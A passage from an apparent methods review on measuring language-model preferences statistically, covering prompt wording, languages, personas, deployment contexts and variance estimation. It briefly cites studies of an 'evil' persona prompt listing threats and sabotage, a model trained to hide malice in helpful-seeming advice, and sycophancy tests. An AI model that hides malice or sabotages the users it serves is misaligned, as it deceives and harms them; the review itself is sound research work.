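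It may also apply to the results of Nguyen and Ahmad, whose program had to extract a number from each reply. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did on only two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may hedge or rephrase its answers in ways that lead their program to extract different values, though they have no direct evidence of this.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models tested, templates explain more of the variance in next-word logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, than questions do. Logits are an even less direct measure of a model's answers, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A template could therefore explain much of the variance without affecting any answer. The originality scores that Haase and colleagues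 used have a different weakness, because longer ideas tended to score higher. These concerns are less relevant to Mazeika and colleagues, who asked for a single letter and found little sensitivity to begin with.

Hua and colleagues also measured mainly average accuracy, which stays the same if a new template makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. When people checked a sample of Gemma-2's answers to difficult science questions, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52% of the questions. In a preference study, such changes are item-by-template effects, which reorder the items, so a stable average is weak evidence that a preference profile is stable.

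An LLM judge can determine what a reply means even when, as with preferences, there is no correct answer to compare it with. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) did this for moral judgments in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collecting 1.1 million replies from eight models on up to 105 short stories in six languages. They classified some of the replies twice, once with a fixed rule that used only the opening "yes" or "no" and once with an LLM judge that used the whole sentence.

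For plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the two readings produced profiles with a correlation of 0.99. For negative questions, such as "Do you not agree?", the correlation fell to 0.67, and the readings conflicted in 31% of replies. A "yes" to such a question can mean either "I agree" or "I don't agree". Huang and colleagues checked a sample of the conflicts with three other judge setups, whose results matched the reading based on the sentence in 93% to 96% of cases. Most of the apparent effect of negative wording therefore came from the rule for reading "yes".

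A smaller wording effect remained in the plain questions. The models tended to answer "no", so they affirmed a judgment about 22 percentage points less often when asked about it than when asked about its opposite. The combination of model and language accounted for 56% of the variance in this tendency. Asking each question in both wordings and averaging the results largely cancels the tendency, much as swapping the options reduces the order effect.

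### Preferences in different languages

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated strongly across the seven languages they tested, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean, for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similar result for a questionnaire about human values, with correlations of at least 0.954 between languages for every model.

These correlations show that a model's overall ranking stays similar across languages, but not that its differences from other models persist. Suppose the variance is 0.50 for the consensus about items, 0.06 for model-specific preferences that persist across languages, and 0.06 for those that change with the language. A model's profiles in two languages would then correlate at 0.56/0.62, or 0.90, although only half of the model-specific variance persists. Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations with those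 for randomly generated utilities, which are easy to exceed. The correlation between two different models answering in the same language would be a stricter baseline.

Huang and colleagues calculated both kinds of correlation. To get a model's distinctive profile, they took its judgment of each story, subtracted the average judgment of all models on that story in the same language, and then subtracted the model's own overall average. The table shows how well profiles agreed when one condition changed. The first three rows use answers in which a letter stood for a full statement.

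| What changes | Whole profile | Distinctive profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question to one ending in "or not?" | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Plain question to negative question | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| One language to another | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Letter answers to free sentences | 0.92 | 0.49 |

The language figures are means over pairs of languages, and the others are medians over combinations of model and language. Each correlation in the last column is roughly the share of variance in a distinctive profile that persists through the change. In Hung's study, the corresponding figure for a change of elicitation format was about 0.10. This suggests that rewording or translating a question alters the differences between models much less than changing the elicitation format does. The comparison is rough because Hung studied different models and items. Huang and colleagues also averaged over several wordings before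 calculating the correlations, which removes some of the wording effects.

The distinctive profiles were stable enough across languages to identify most models. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the most similar profile among the other 47 came from the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. With free sentences, the number fell to 15, possibly because stories more often received the highest or lowest possible score, which made the models harder to tell apart.

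Huang and colleagues also report that differences between language models accounted for 84% of the variance in average judgments in the four languages with the most stories. Because those averages combine all the stories, the figure measures how much the language models differ in overall severity (the model effect in the crossed model), not how much they differ in which acts they condemn.

Large changes on a few items can also occur despite a high overall correlation. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, varied the language, option order and option symbols of multiple-choice questions about values. Models that answered consistently gave language-specific answers only on certain questions. Researchers who care about particular outcomes, such as shutdown, should therefore report the effect of language on each outcome as well as the overall correlation.

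### Separating language from translation

With one translation per language, a study can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translator's choices. Suppose languages have a variance of 0.01 and different translations into the same language have a variance of 0.02. The estimated language component would then be about 0.03, three times its true size. Translators' choices also inflate the item-by-language component, because a translator may make one outcome sound more attractive and another less so. With two or more independent translations into each language, a researcher could estimate the translation variance and subtract it.

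Translation errors usually make languages look more different, so they can't easily explain the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found. But a translation that follows the English closely could make languages look too similar if people would normally phrase the question differently. Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing the question templates separately in each language. They used two machine translations of each story but paired them with different evaluative words, so a comparison of the translations would also reflect the difference in words. No fluent speaker reviewed the Korean or French material.

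Prompt language can also be tied to other factors, such as the country of the person described. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, studied which gender LLMs associate with various jobs and household tasks. Their Hindi prompts always described an Indian person and their Swahili prompts a Kenyan one, while their English prompts covered all four countries in the study. The researchers could therefore compare Hindi with English for India, but couldn't test whether Hindi has the same effect when the person is Kenyan.

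They also found that language and format interacted. When the LLMs wrote stories and scripts, the characters were more often male than the LLMs' direct answers implied. Outside the United States, this shift was significant in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili but much smaller and not significant in English. A study that tests format only in English could therefore miss an effect that appears in other languages.

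The language of the answer can matter separately from the language of the prompt. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tests all four combinations of English and Norwegian prompts and answers. With English prompts, answers averaged 428 words in English and 204 in Norwegian. With Norwegian prompts, they averaged 268 words in English and 345 in Norwegian, so the effect of each language on length depended on the other. In a forced choice, the answer is only a letter, but a model that reasons first may do so in either language, so researchers should record which one it used.

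The scoring method can also behave differently in each language, which may have affected Żatuchin's study of brands. The classifier that scored the answers had learned to recognize sentiment from tweets in eight languages, but English was the only language in the study that was among them. It scored the tone of the whole answer and was not given the brand that the question was about. The language component of 26.5% could therefore reflect differences in the answers, differences in how the classifier scores each language, or both.

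Removing English reduced the language variance by 93% and the total variance by 65%. The variance between brands fell by almost half, but its share of the total rose from 1.5% to 2.2% because the total fell proportionally more. Readers who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that brands matter more in the other seven languages.

Żatuchin's main-effects model also leaves the interaction between brand and language in the residual. That interaction would show whether a particular brand comes across better in Polish than in Czech, which is probably what a company would most want to know. The 15 prompts also set different tasks, from describing a brand to saying whether to recommend it, and some never named the brand. Żatuchin repeated three of the tasks about five times in each combination of brand, language and provider, so a fuller model of those answers could separate the interactions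 from the noise between repeats. It still could not separate differences in the answers from differences in how the classifier scores each language. That would require people to label a sample of answers in each language, which Żatuchin recommends doing before interpreting any difference between languages.

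## Personas and deployment contexts: noise or part of the preference

Averaging over paraphrases is easy to defend because paraphrases have the same meaning, but averaging is harder to defend when the prompts also give the model a character to play or a job to do. If a model ranks outcomes one way when asked directly and another way while writing a video script, a researcher can treat the difference as measurement error or report two preferences. The researcher can't tell from the data alone which is right, but the choice changes how reliable the results look and what they mean.

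### Two ways to treat a setting

Personas and deployment contexts are both settings in which a model makes choices. One approach treats these settings as a random facet, so the researcher samples several and averages the scores across them to estimate what the model prefers in general.

The best argument for averaging is that people usually want general claims. A model's answers about its own retirement would matter much less if it gave them only in one style of interview. Safety researchers also need to predict choices in untested settings, and an average over many settings usually predicts behavior in a new one better than the result from any single setting. Averaging requires a population of settings to sample from. Records of how people use a model could supply one for deployment contexts, along with sensible weights, but the population that personas come from is much less clear.

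The other approach treats each setting as a condition with its own preference. Its best argument is that responding to the situation isn't an error. Someone who likes coffee in the morning and wine in the evening has two clear preferences, and the average describes neither. Latent state-trait theory, long used in psychology, divides behavior into a stable trait, a state that depends on the situation, and measurement error. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) applies the theory to language models and their users. Psychologists still consider personality real, even though stable differences between people typically make up only 20% to 40% of the variance in moment-to-moment behavior for the Big Five traits.

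Averaging over contexts can also hide the result that matters most for a particular deployment. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself with preventing one human death in each of seven world regions. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked restraining the AI above saving the life in six of the regions. It did so in two regions when writing a vlog (video blog) script, and in none in the other three contexts. A company that sells a homework assistant needs the school-essay result rather than the average.

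### One statistical model for both

A mixed model can hold both kinds of preference. For a single language model, let $y_{icwr}$ be the score of item i in setting c, under wording w of that setting, on replicate r:

$$y_{icwr} = \mu_c + P_i + D_{ic} + W_{iw} + e_{icwr}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average score in the setting, $P_i$ is the common profile, $D_{ic}$ is how far the item departs from that profile in this setting, and $W_{iw}$ is the effect of the particular wording on the item. Wordings are nested within settings, because a description of a news article can't also describe a vlog. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) similarly writes behavior as a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise.

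The general preference is $P_i$, and the preference in a setting is $P_i + D_{ic}$. Researchers on the two sides can therefore fit the same equation and disagree only about whether $D_{ic}$ counts as error. Suppose the variances of P, D and W are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, and the noise between replicates is negligible. A study with one setting and two wordings has a reliability of

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50+0.30+0.05} = 0.59 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.50+0.30}{0.50+0.30+0.05} = 0.94$$

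The first figure is for the general preference and the second is for the preference in that setting. With five settings and two wordings of each, the first figure rises to 0.88.

In lme4, with the settings' average scores as fixed effects and the items as random, the model is:

```
lmer(score ~ setting + (1|item) + (1|item:setting)
     + (1|wording) + (1|item:wording), data = d)
```

Each wording needs a unique label. Otherwise, lme4 treats the first wording of one setting and the first wording of another as the same wording. Partial pooling pulls the estimates for a setting with few answers toward the common profile. When a study includes several language models, both P and D split into a part that the models share and a part specific to each.

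### Five deployment contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million pairwise decisions from five language models. In four contexts, the prompt began by telling the model it was writing a Reddit post, a news article, a school essay or a vlog script, and ended by telling it to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, neutral context contained only the question.

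One experiment had models compare 15 countries on six questions, four subjective (such as which country has better vibes) and two factual (such as which has a higher life expectancy). For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests, and also in 37% of the 60 tests on Llama 3.3 70B. On that model, paraphrasing the lines that set the context changed the choices significantly in 10% of tests (3 of 30), and changing the temperature did so in 5% (8 of 150).

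The second experiment fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes. The rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. These results are compatible, as they were for changes of language. A correlation of 0.96 leaves only about 4% of the variance in ranks to context and noise together. The outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so context is unlikely to change their broad order, and the average change was 2.5 places out of 50. Five contexts also make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to show a significant change. Among the outcomes that concern human lives in different regions, which differ less from one another, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88. The share of variance due to context therefore depends on the items, and including a few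 catastrophes can make that share look small.

Exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's, varied more across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each ratio in five contexts and found that the largest value was a median of 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this spread comes from comparing the extremes of five values, since the typical factor between two contexts was 1.55.

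The ratios also depend heavily on the outcome "no change", the zero point in every context, because a shift in its appeal changes every exchange rate. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, for a ratio of 2. If a new context only makes "no change" less attractive by 1, the utilities become 3 and 2, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Such a shift is plausible, since Mistral Small 4 showed a strong preference against the status quo in the Reddit context. Ratios also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which probably explains why the factor exceeded 20 for about a tenth of the pairs. Utility differences between outcomes avoid both problems, but they require a common scale across contexts.

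### Counting significant cells

The figures for context (37%), paraphrase (10%) and temperature (5%) are shares of tests that passed a threshold, not shares of variance. Whether a test passes depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. If a context raises a choice rate from 0.50 to 0.60, the difference has a standard error of about 0.16 with 20 answers in each context and 0.02 with 1,000, so only a study with the larger sample is likely to detect it.

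Even with no real effect, about 5% of tests should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and about 5% did for temperature.

Trhlik and colleagues' robustness checks show that the number of significant results can rise while an effect shrinks. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without reasoning first, the number of significant cells for context rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, but on the subjective questions, context had a smaller effect on how the model ranked richer and poorer countries. Without reasoning, the model's answers agreed more often across the two option orders, so the tests could detect smaller differences. The count also depends on the test. The test behind the 37% adds up shifts over all pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel. A test that compared each country's rank found a significant change in at least one comparison for 75.6% of country-question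 combinations when the context changed and 34.4% when the wording changed.

The published results do allow a small variance calculation. This table shows how many places higher Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries of the Global North, such as Canada and Japan, than countries of the Global South, such as Brazil and Kenya, on the subjective questions:

| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
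| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Half the average squared difference between the two columns is 0.02, which estimates the variance due to wording and sampling noise. The row averages have a variance of 0.54, and subtracting half of 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.53 for the variance due to context. This is more than 20 times the variance due to wording and sampling noise, while the counts of significant cells differ by a factor of less than four.

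This ratio applies to one summary of one model's answers. The contrast is weaker for individual countries, where the average shift was 1.03 places between contexts (on the subjective questions) and 0.36 places between wordings (on all six questions). The paraphrases were also mild, such as replacing "writing" with "composing". Trhlik and colleagues have good evidence that these contexts matter more than these paraphrases, but larger changes in wording could narrow the gap.

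### A shift in a consistent direction

About three quarters of the context variance of 0.53 in the table comes from the vlog. The variance alone doesn't show which context contributed most or in which direction the models moved. Compared with its own average over the five contexts, each of the five language models moved toward the Global South in the vlog and toward the Global North in the neutral context.

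When every model moves the same way, a fixed effect is more informative than a random one because it predicts what the next model will do. This effect enters the statistical model as a fixed interaction between context and region. Averaged over the two wordings, the vlog context lowers the North's advantage for Llama 3.3 70B by 1.26 places relative to the five-context average, and the neutral context raises it by 0.45. The remaining deviations of individual countries can stay random, and they still represent the uncertainty about contexts outside the study, such as legal or medical writing.

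In these data, the neutral context, a bare question, sits near one end of the range. In the utility experiment, only Reddit differed more from the other contexts. This matters for earlier studies, which mostly asked bare questions, because researchers might regard a bare question as the absence of context and therefore as the best measure of what a model prefers by itself.

None of this establishes why the choices change. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that contexts may activate different systems of judgment acquired in training, but they leave open whether the preferences themselves shift or the model only adjusts to what it infers the user wants. They chose deployment contexts over personas because a writing task doesn't tell the model to be someone else. But the vlog script has to be written in the first person, as the user who will present it. The vlog has the largest context effect in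 the table, and some of that could be a persona effect. Comparing it with a third-person vlog script would help separate the two.

### Seven personas

Explicit personas can change preferences far more. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to do. They fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks under seven personas: the default assistant (with no persona prompt), a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character.

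The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's. Across all pairs of personas, correlations ranged from −0.27 (the slacker and the evil persona) to 0.51 (the mathematician and the strategist). To check the default, the researchers tried the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" on 200 tasks, and the resulting utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from no prompt.

These correlations show how much the persona variance estimated for a single language model depends on the personas chosen. If the utilities are standardized within each persona, the common profile's share of the variance in a two-persona study is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Personas would account for at most 2.5% of the variance in a study that compared no prompt with the "helpful assistant" prompt, and for 49% in a study of the mathematician and the strategist. With the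 default assistant and the evil persona, the estimate for the common profile would be negative, and the researcher would set it to zero and report that personas account for all of the variance.

Gilg and colleagues deliberately chose personas that differ. They measured 15 persona prompts on a smaller set of tasks, grouped them by similarity and sampled from the groups, treating personas correlated above 0.75 as redundant. This suited their aim of testing whether very different personas share internal representations, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much preferences vary across the personas people actually use.

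Studies of personality tests show the same dependence. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave language models personas with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, then scored the models on an ADHD questionnaire. The personas accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the self-reports, compared with 3.7% in *Measure what Matters*. The two studies used different tests, but the personas' share is bound to be large when they vary in exactly the trait being measured.

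The evil persona also shows a limit of the simple mixed model. With one variance for P and one for D, the model implies the same non-negative expected correlation between every pair of settings. Replacing `(1|item) + (1|item:setting)` with `(0 + setting|item)` removes this restriction by estimating a variance for each setting and a correlation for each pair. Seven settings then require 28 parameters, which can reasonably be estimated from 6,000 tasks but not from 15 items.

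### Is there a preference underneath?

Persona prompts often state the preferences that the study then measures. The mathematician's prompt, for instance, tells the model that it would always rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose. The resulting utilities partly measure how well the model follows instructions, which is a good reason not to average them into an estimate of the model's own preferences.

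Setting the prompted personas aside doesn't fully solve the problem, because Gilg and colleagues regard the default assistant as a persona too, one that training has made the default. To look for something more basic inside the model, they trained a linear probe on the default assistant alone. The probe is a simple formula that predicts utilities from the model's internal activations. When applied to the evil persona's activations, its predictions correlated at 0.243 with that persona's utilities, even though the two personas' utilities correlate negatively with each other. The personas therefore seem to share some of the model's internal representation of preferences.

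Personas can share machinery without sharing preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe's predictions for a new persona were biased toward the persona it was trained on, and they found no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the personas. This is evidence against treating an average over personas as the model's true underlying preference. The average is still a legitimate summary, but only of the personas included in it. They also suggest that personas are more plausible subjects of welfare than models are, because having welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Anyone who accepts that argument should report each persona's preferences separately.

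### The persona and its wording

Each persona in that study had one prompt. The evil persona is a character called Damien Kross, whose prompt lists threats, toxic content and sabotage among the things he wants to help with. The correlation of −0.146 was measured with this prompt, and another writer's evil character might produce a different figure. One result suggests that the wording isn't the whole explanation. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, with no persona prompt, had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model. But that is a different model with a different character, so the close match may be a coincidence.

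Running the same prompt again can't separate the effect of a persona from the effect of its wording. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as invented respondents, with three identical calls for each. On average, stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in its answers. The answers are therefore repeatable, but those differences include any effect of how each persona description was worded.

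Separating the two requires independent wordings of each persona, such as the two sets of rewritten complaints in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. Priest, its author, used 1,000 complaints about financial companies and 36 personas, which combined age, education, social status and location, and ran every version through the decision system Jev under six orders of the answer options. Within complaints, the variance in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy divided as follows:

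| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects present in both sets of rewrites | 1.58% |
| Differences between the two rewriting models | 47.1% |
| Complaint-by-persona effects that differ between the sets | 38.9% |
| Option order and noise | 12.4% |

The 38.9% is probably mostly due to paraphrase, but it could include persona effects that only one rewriting model conveyed. Each set has only one rewrite per persona, so the design can't separate the two.

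With only one set of rewrites, the 47.1% would have been counted as differences between complaints, because it shifts all versions of a complaint together, and the 38.9% as persona effects. Personas would then have appeared to account for about 76% of the remaining variance, although effects present in both sets accounted for only about 3% of it.

This study measures Jev's decisions about other people's complaints, not Jev's own preferences, and the personas belong to the people complaining. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a persona prompt changes a model's preferences. The effect of a persona prompt may well be larger, because it usually describes a character outright, while these rewrites only implied one through style. The need for independent wordings still applies, because two paraphrases by the same writer could share that writer's habits. The 47.1% figure suggests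 that such habits can matter a great deal, though it comes from only two rewriting models.

A preference study could have two or more people or models write every persona independently from the same short brief. The writers should check that the prompts describe the same character, because rewriting can change the content as well as the style. In Priest's study, one LLM auditor judged that 3.3% of the rewrites had altered a fact that could affect the remedy, and another put the figure at 11.7%, even though the instructions were to preserve every fact. The equivalent for a persona would be if one writer's slacker disliked long tasks and another's refused to work at all.

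## Few levels, missing answers and misleading variance shares

Priest's study used two rewriting models, which provide almost no information about how much writers vary in general. Preference studies often estimate a variance from two to five models, formats or personas, and the reported estimate looks as precise as one from hundreds of items.

### Too few levels

However many answers a study collects, the variance between templates depends on one effect per template. Suppose these effects are independent draws from a normal distribution and the study measures each of them exactly. If n templates have a sample variance of s², the 95% interval for the true variance is

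$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \;\text{ to }\; \frac{(n-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}$$

where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the limits as multiples of the estimate:

| Levels | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 to 1,018 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
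| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

If choice rates under five templates have a standard deviation of 0.10, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.29. Sampling noise in the rates widens this range further.

A large dataset can still have few levels. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, programs that wrap a model in extra steps such as splitting up the task. Gringras then estimated how well a model's average safety score would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds, using only five models because one had no valid results on one benchmark. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Three alternative analyses gave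 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37, all with intervals that included zero. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on a single composite score.

That interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws five models with replacement from the original five and recalculates the coefficient. A draw contains only 3.4 different models on average, so even this very wide interval is approximate. Lin recommends the bootstrap as a check on other methods and warns against relying on it to make up for a small number of models. With fewer than five models, Lin considers every method of inference highly unreliable and suggests generalizing over items instead.

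Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with personas in *CoMPASS*, which tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. An LLM played four users, among them a 22-year-old student and a 58-year-old widower, in 800 conversations with eight models. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the effect of persona negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was 19.8%, even though persona accounted for only 3.1% of the random-effect variance. With four personas, the 95% interval for this ratio of standard deviations is roughly 11% to 74%, so we can't tell from the data whether the true ratio is below 15%.

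The only real remedy is to add levels. If that is impossible, it is better to treat the factor as fixed and report the result for each level, because four persona averages are more informative than one poorly estimated variance.

### Zero and negative estimates

In the worked example, we estimated the model-by-item component as the difference between two mean squares, divided by 15. If the true component is zero, the two mean squares have the same expected value, so the estimate is negative about half the time. REML software normally sets the estimate to zero instead, and lme4 reports a "singular" fit.

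An item's estimated coefficient can also be zero when its true coefficient is substantial. Four of Hung's 15 items had an estimate of zero. With five models, five formats and normally distributed effects, an item whose true coefficient is 0.50 has about a 26% chance of being estimated at zero or less. If all 15 items had a true coefficient of 0.50, about four would come out at zero. Hung therefore interprets these zeros as a failure to separate the differences between models from noise.

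A zero is more informative in a much larger design. The variance analysis in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* used 432,000 scores, and its only negative estimate was −0.000000011, for the interaction between persona and option order. A value so close to zero, from 36 personas and six orders, suggests that the effect is tiny. The paper also reports the negative value before replacing it with zero. This is good practice because the replacement removes negative errors and keeps positive ones, which biases averages upward. Averages of a component over many items should therefore use the original values.

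A null simulation shows how large an estimate can get by chance. The researcher generates many datasets of the same size without the effect, analyzes each like the real data, and compares the results with the observed estimate. Kriegmair and Wulff used a parametric bootstrap, which generates the data from the fitted statistical model without the term in question. Hung simulated the answers and ran them through each scoring method, which takes more work but also captures errors that the scoring adds.

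A null simulation can show that an effect is larger than chance would produce, but not that an effect is absent. To support a claim of absence, the researcher should simulate data containing an effect of the smallest size that would matter and count how often the analysis misses it. The 26% figure comes from such a calculation, done with a formula instead of a simulation.

Bayesian fitting avoids variance estimates of exactly zero because the usual priors spread their probability over positive values, so the posterior average is always positive, even if the effect doesn't exist. A careful report therefore gives the upper limit of the credible interval to show how large the effect could still be. With only a few levels, however, this limit may depend mostly on the prior.

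### Sampling noise that looks like a prompt effect

Templates appear to differ even when only chance separates them, because the average of a few answers is itself noisy. If each template has n answers, the variance of the template averages is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_t) = \sigma^2_T + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n}$$

Suppose the true choice rate for a pair of items averages 0.50 and has a standard deviation of 0.10 across templates. With ten answers per template, the observed rates have a variance of about 0.034, of which 0.010 comes from the templates. A researcher who calculates the standard deviation of the observed rates will report 0.18 instead of 0.10. For an observed rate p̂ based on n answers, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) estimates the sampling variance. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the variance of the observed rates removes the bias.

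Kunievsky and Evans (2026) examined this bias in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, using questions that ask for numerical estimates, such as how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour. They created ten paraphrases of each question by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English, and collected 25 answers per prompt from each of five language models. They suggest that the simple method is reasonably stable only if most prompts have at least 20 to 30 answers and very few have fewer than about five. A mixed model fitted by REML needed far fewer answers. Averaged over the five language models, its estimate of the paraphrases' share of the variance was 15.7% with all 25 answers and 15.8% with only five. The simple method would have overestimated the wording variance by almost 60% with five answers and by about 12% with 25.

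Sums of squares have the same bias. *DEPART* (2026), which studies differences in LLM accuracy between languages, notes that they measure variance explained, not variance components. In a study with three replicates of each of 600 combinations of model, item and template, the combinations would "explain" about a third of the variance even if every answer were random.

If only summary results are available, their standard errors can take the place of replicates, as in the two-stage analysis of fitted utilities. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how much results vary between model and temperature settings in experiments where LLMs choose between options with several attributes.

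All of these corrections require some measure of noise. With one answer per prompt, no statistical model can separate the highest-order interaction from the residual. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how changes to a prompt affect benchmark answers, ran each altered question once and acknowledges that its prompt component includes any variation between runs. Repeating even a random tenth of the prompts would have made it possible to estimate that variation.

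### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because identical answers can hide a weak preference. It can also move the uncertainty into the template component. Suppose a model has a 45%, 48%, 52% and 55% chance of choosing free time over a harder task under four templates. At temperature 1, the choice rates have a true standard deviation of 0.04 across templates. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the task under the first two templates and free time under the other two, so the standard deviation is 0.58. If the chances were instead 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, the model would always choose free time at temperature zero, and the standard deviation would be zero.

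Researchers can avoid both distortions if the answer is a single letter and the model's probabilities are available. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that a model picks such an answer by a rule with the same form as the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. The raw scores for the option labels can therefore measure preference strength. These scores are less useful when the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning may have already settled the answer.

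When only a model's text output is available, sampling several answers at temperature 1 is usually better than taking one answer at temperature zero. For all ten models that Kriegmair and Wulff tested, averages of sampled ratings matched human ratings more closely than temperature-zero ratings did, although the average correlation rose by only 0.032.

### Variance in the wrong component

Interactions left out of the statistical model often end up in the residual. Gringras included only two-way interactions in the main breakdown of the safety scores, which left a residual of 77.6% of the variance. Adding the interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark reduced the residual by about 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the 0.5% due to scaffolds themselves. This interaction includes differences that matter in practice. With the map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 percentage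 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

Interactions with a condition that never varies are harder to notice. As Messing explains, holding the temperature fixed removes its main effect but not its interactions. If the item "free time" scores unusually high at the one temperature in the study, the estimated item effect includes that excess. Separating the two requires running part of the study at a second temperature.

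Most mixed models also assume that all language models are equally noisy. When they aren't, the single residual variance is an average across them, so the analysis shrinks a noisy language model's deviations too little and a steady one's real preferences too much. Estimating a separate residual variance for each language model can help, and many mixed-model packages allow it.

Unequal noise also makes variance shares misleading to compare between models. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) used GPT and Llama models to invent economic crises. The prompt explained 95% of the variance in the shock to growth for GPT and 41% for Llama. But Llama's scenarios varied four to seven times as much under similar prompts, and the paper warns that this lowers Llama's share even if the prompts affect both models equally. If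 the prompt effects were identical and Llama's residual standard deviation were five times as large, GPT's share would be 95% and Llama's 43%. The gap between the reported shares is therefore not evidence that Llama responds less to the prompt.

Answers at the end of a scale create false interactions. Suppose a template raises every rating by one point on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that already answers 5 can't show the increase, so the analysis counts part of the shared template effect as model-by-template variance. The residual variance also shrinks for models near the end of the scale, which makes their answers look unusually reliable.

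The two LLM judges in *CoMPASS* scored replies from 0 to 3, and one gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies while the other did so for 8.9%. They ranked the eight models almost identically, but the highest model average was 7.1 times the lowest for the first judge and 2.4 times for the second. They also disagreed about the direction of the effect in seven of the study's 24 main comparisons. An ordinal model with separate thresholds for each judge would account for some of the difference between the judges, but no statistical model can recover distinctions between replies that all received a 0.

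Sometimes nearly all the data have the same value. In Żatuchin's study of brands, 92% of the sentiment scores were exactly zero because the scoring rule assigned zero to every neutral answer. In such cases, it is clearer to analyze first whether an answer is neutral, and then how positive or negative the other answers are.

### Refusals and unusable answers

Refusals are rarely random. In Hung's study, they depended on both the model and the format, and leaving out the three models with missing scores meant that the results described only the other five. Dropping individual refusals has a similar effect. If a model refuses to answer about the outcomes it would rate lowest, the remaining items differ less and the item variance component shrinks.

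Suppose a study asks a model 100 times whether it prefers free time or a longer memory, using two templates 50 times each:

| | Answers | Refusals | Chose free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 45 | 5 | 36 |
| Template B | 25 | 25 | 13 |

Complete-case analysis uses only the 70 answers and gives a choice rate of 49/70, or 0.70. This rate describes the prompts that the model answered, and it gives template A almost twice the weight of template B.

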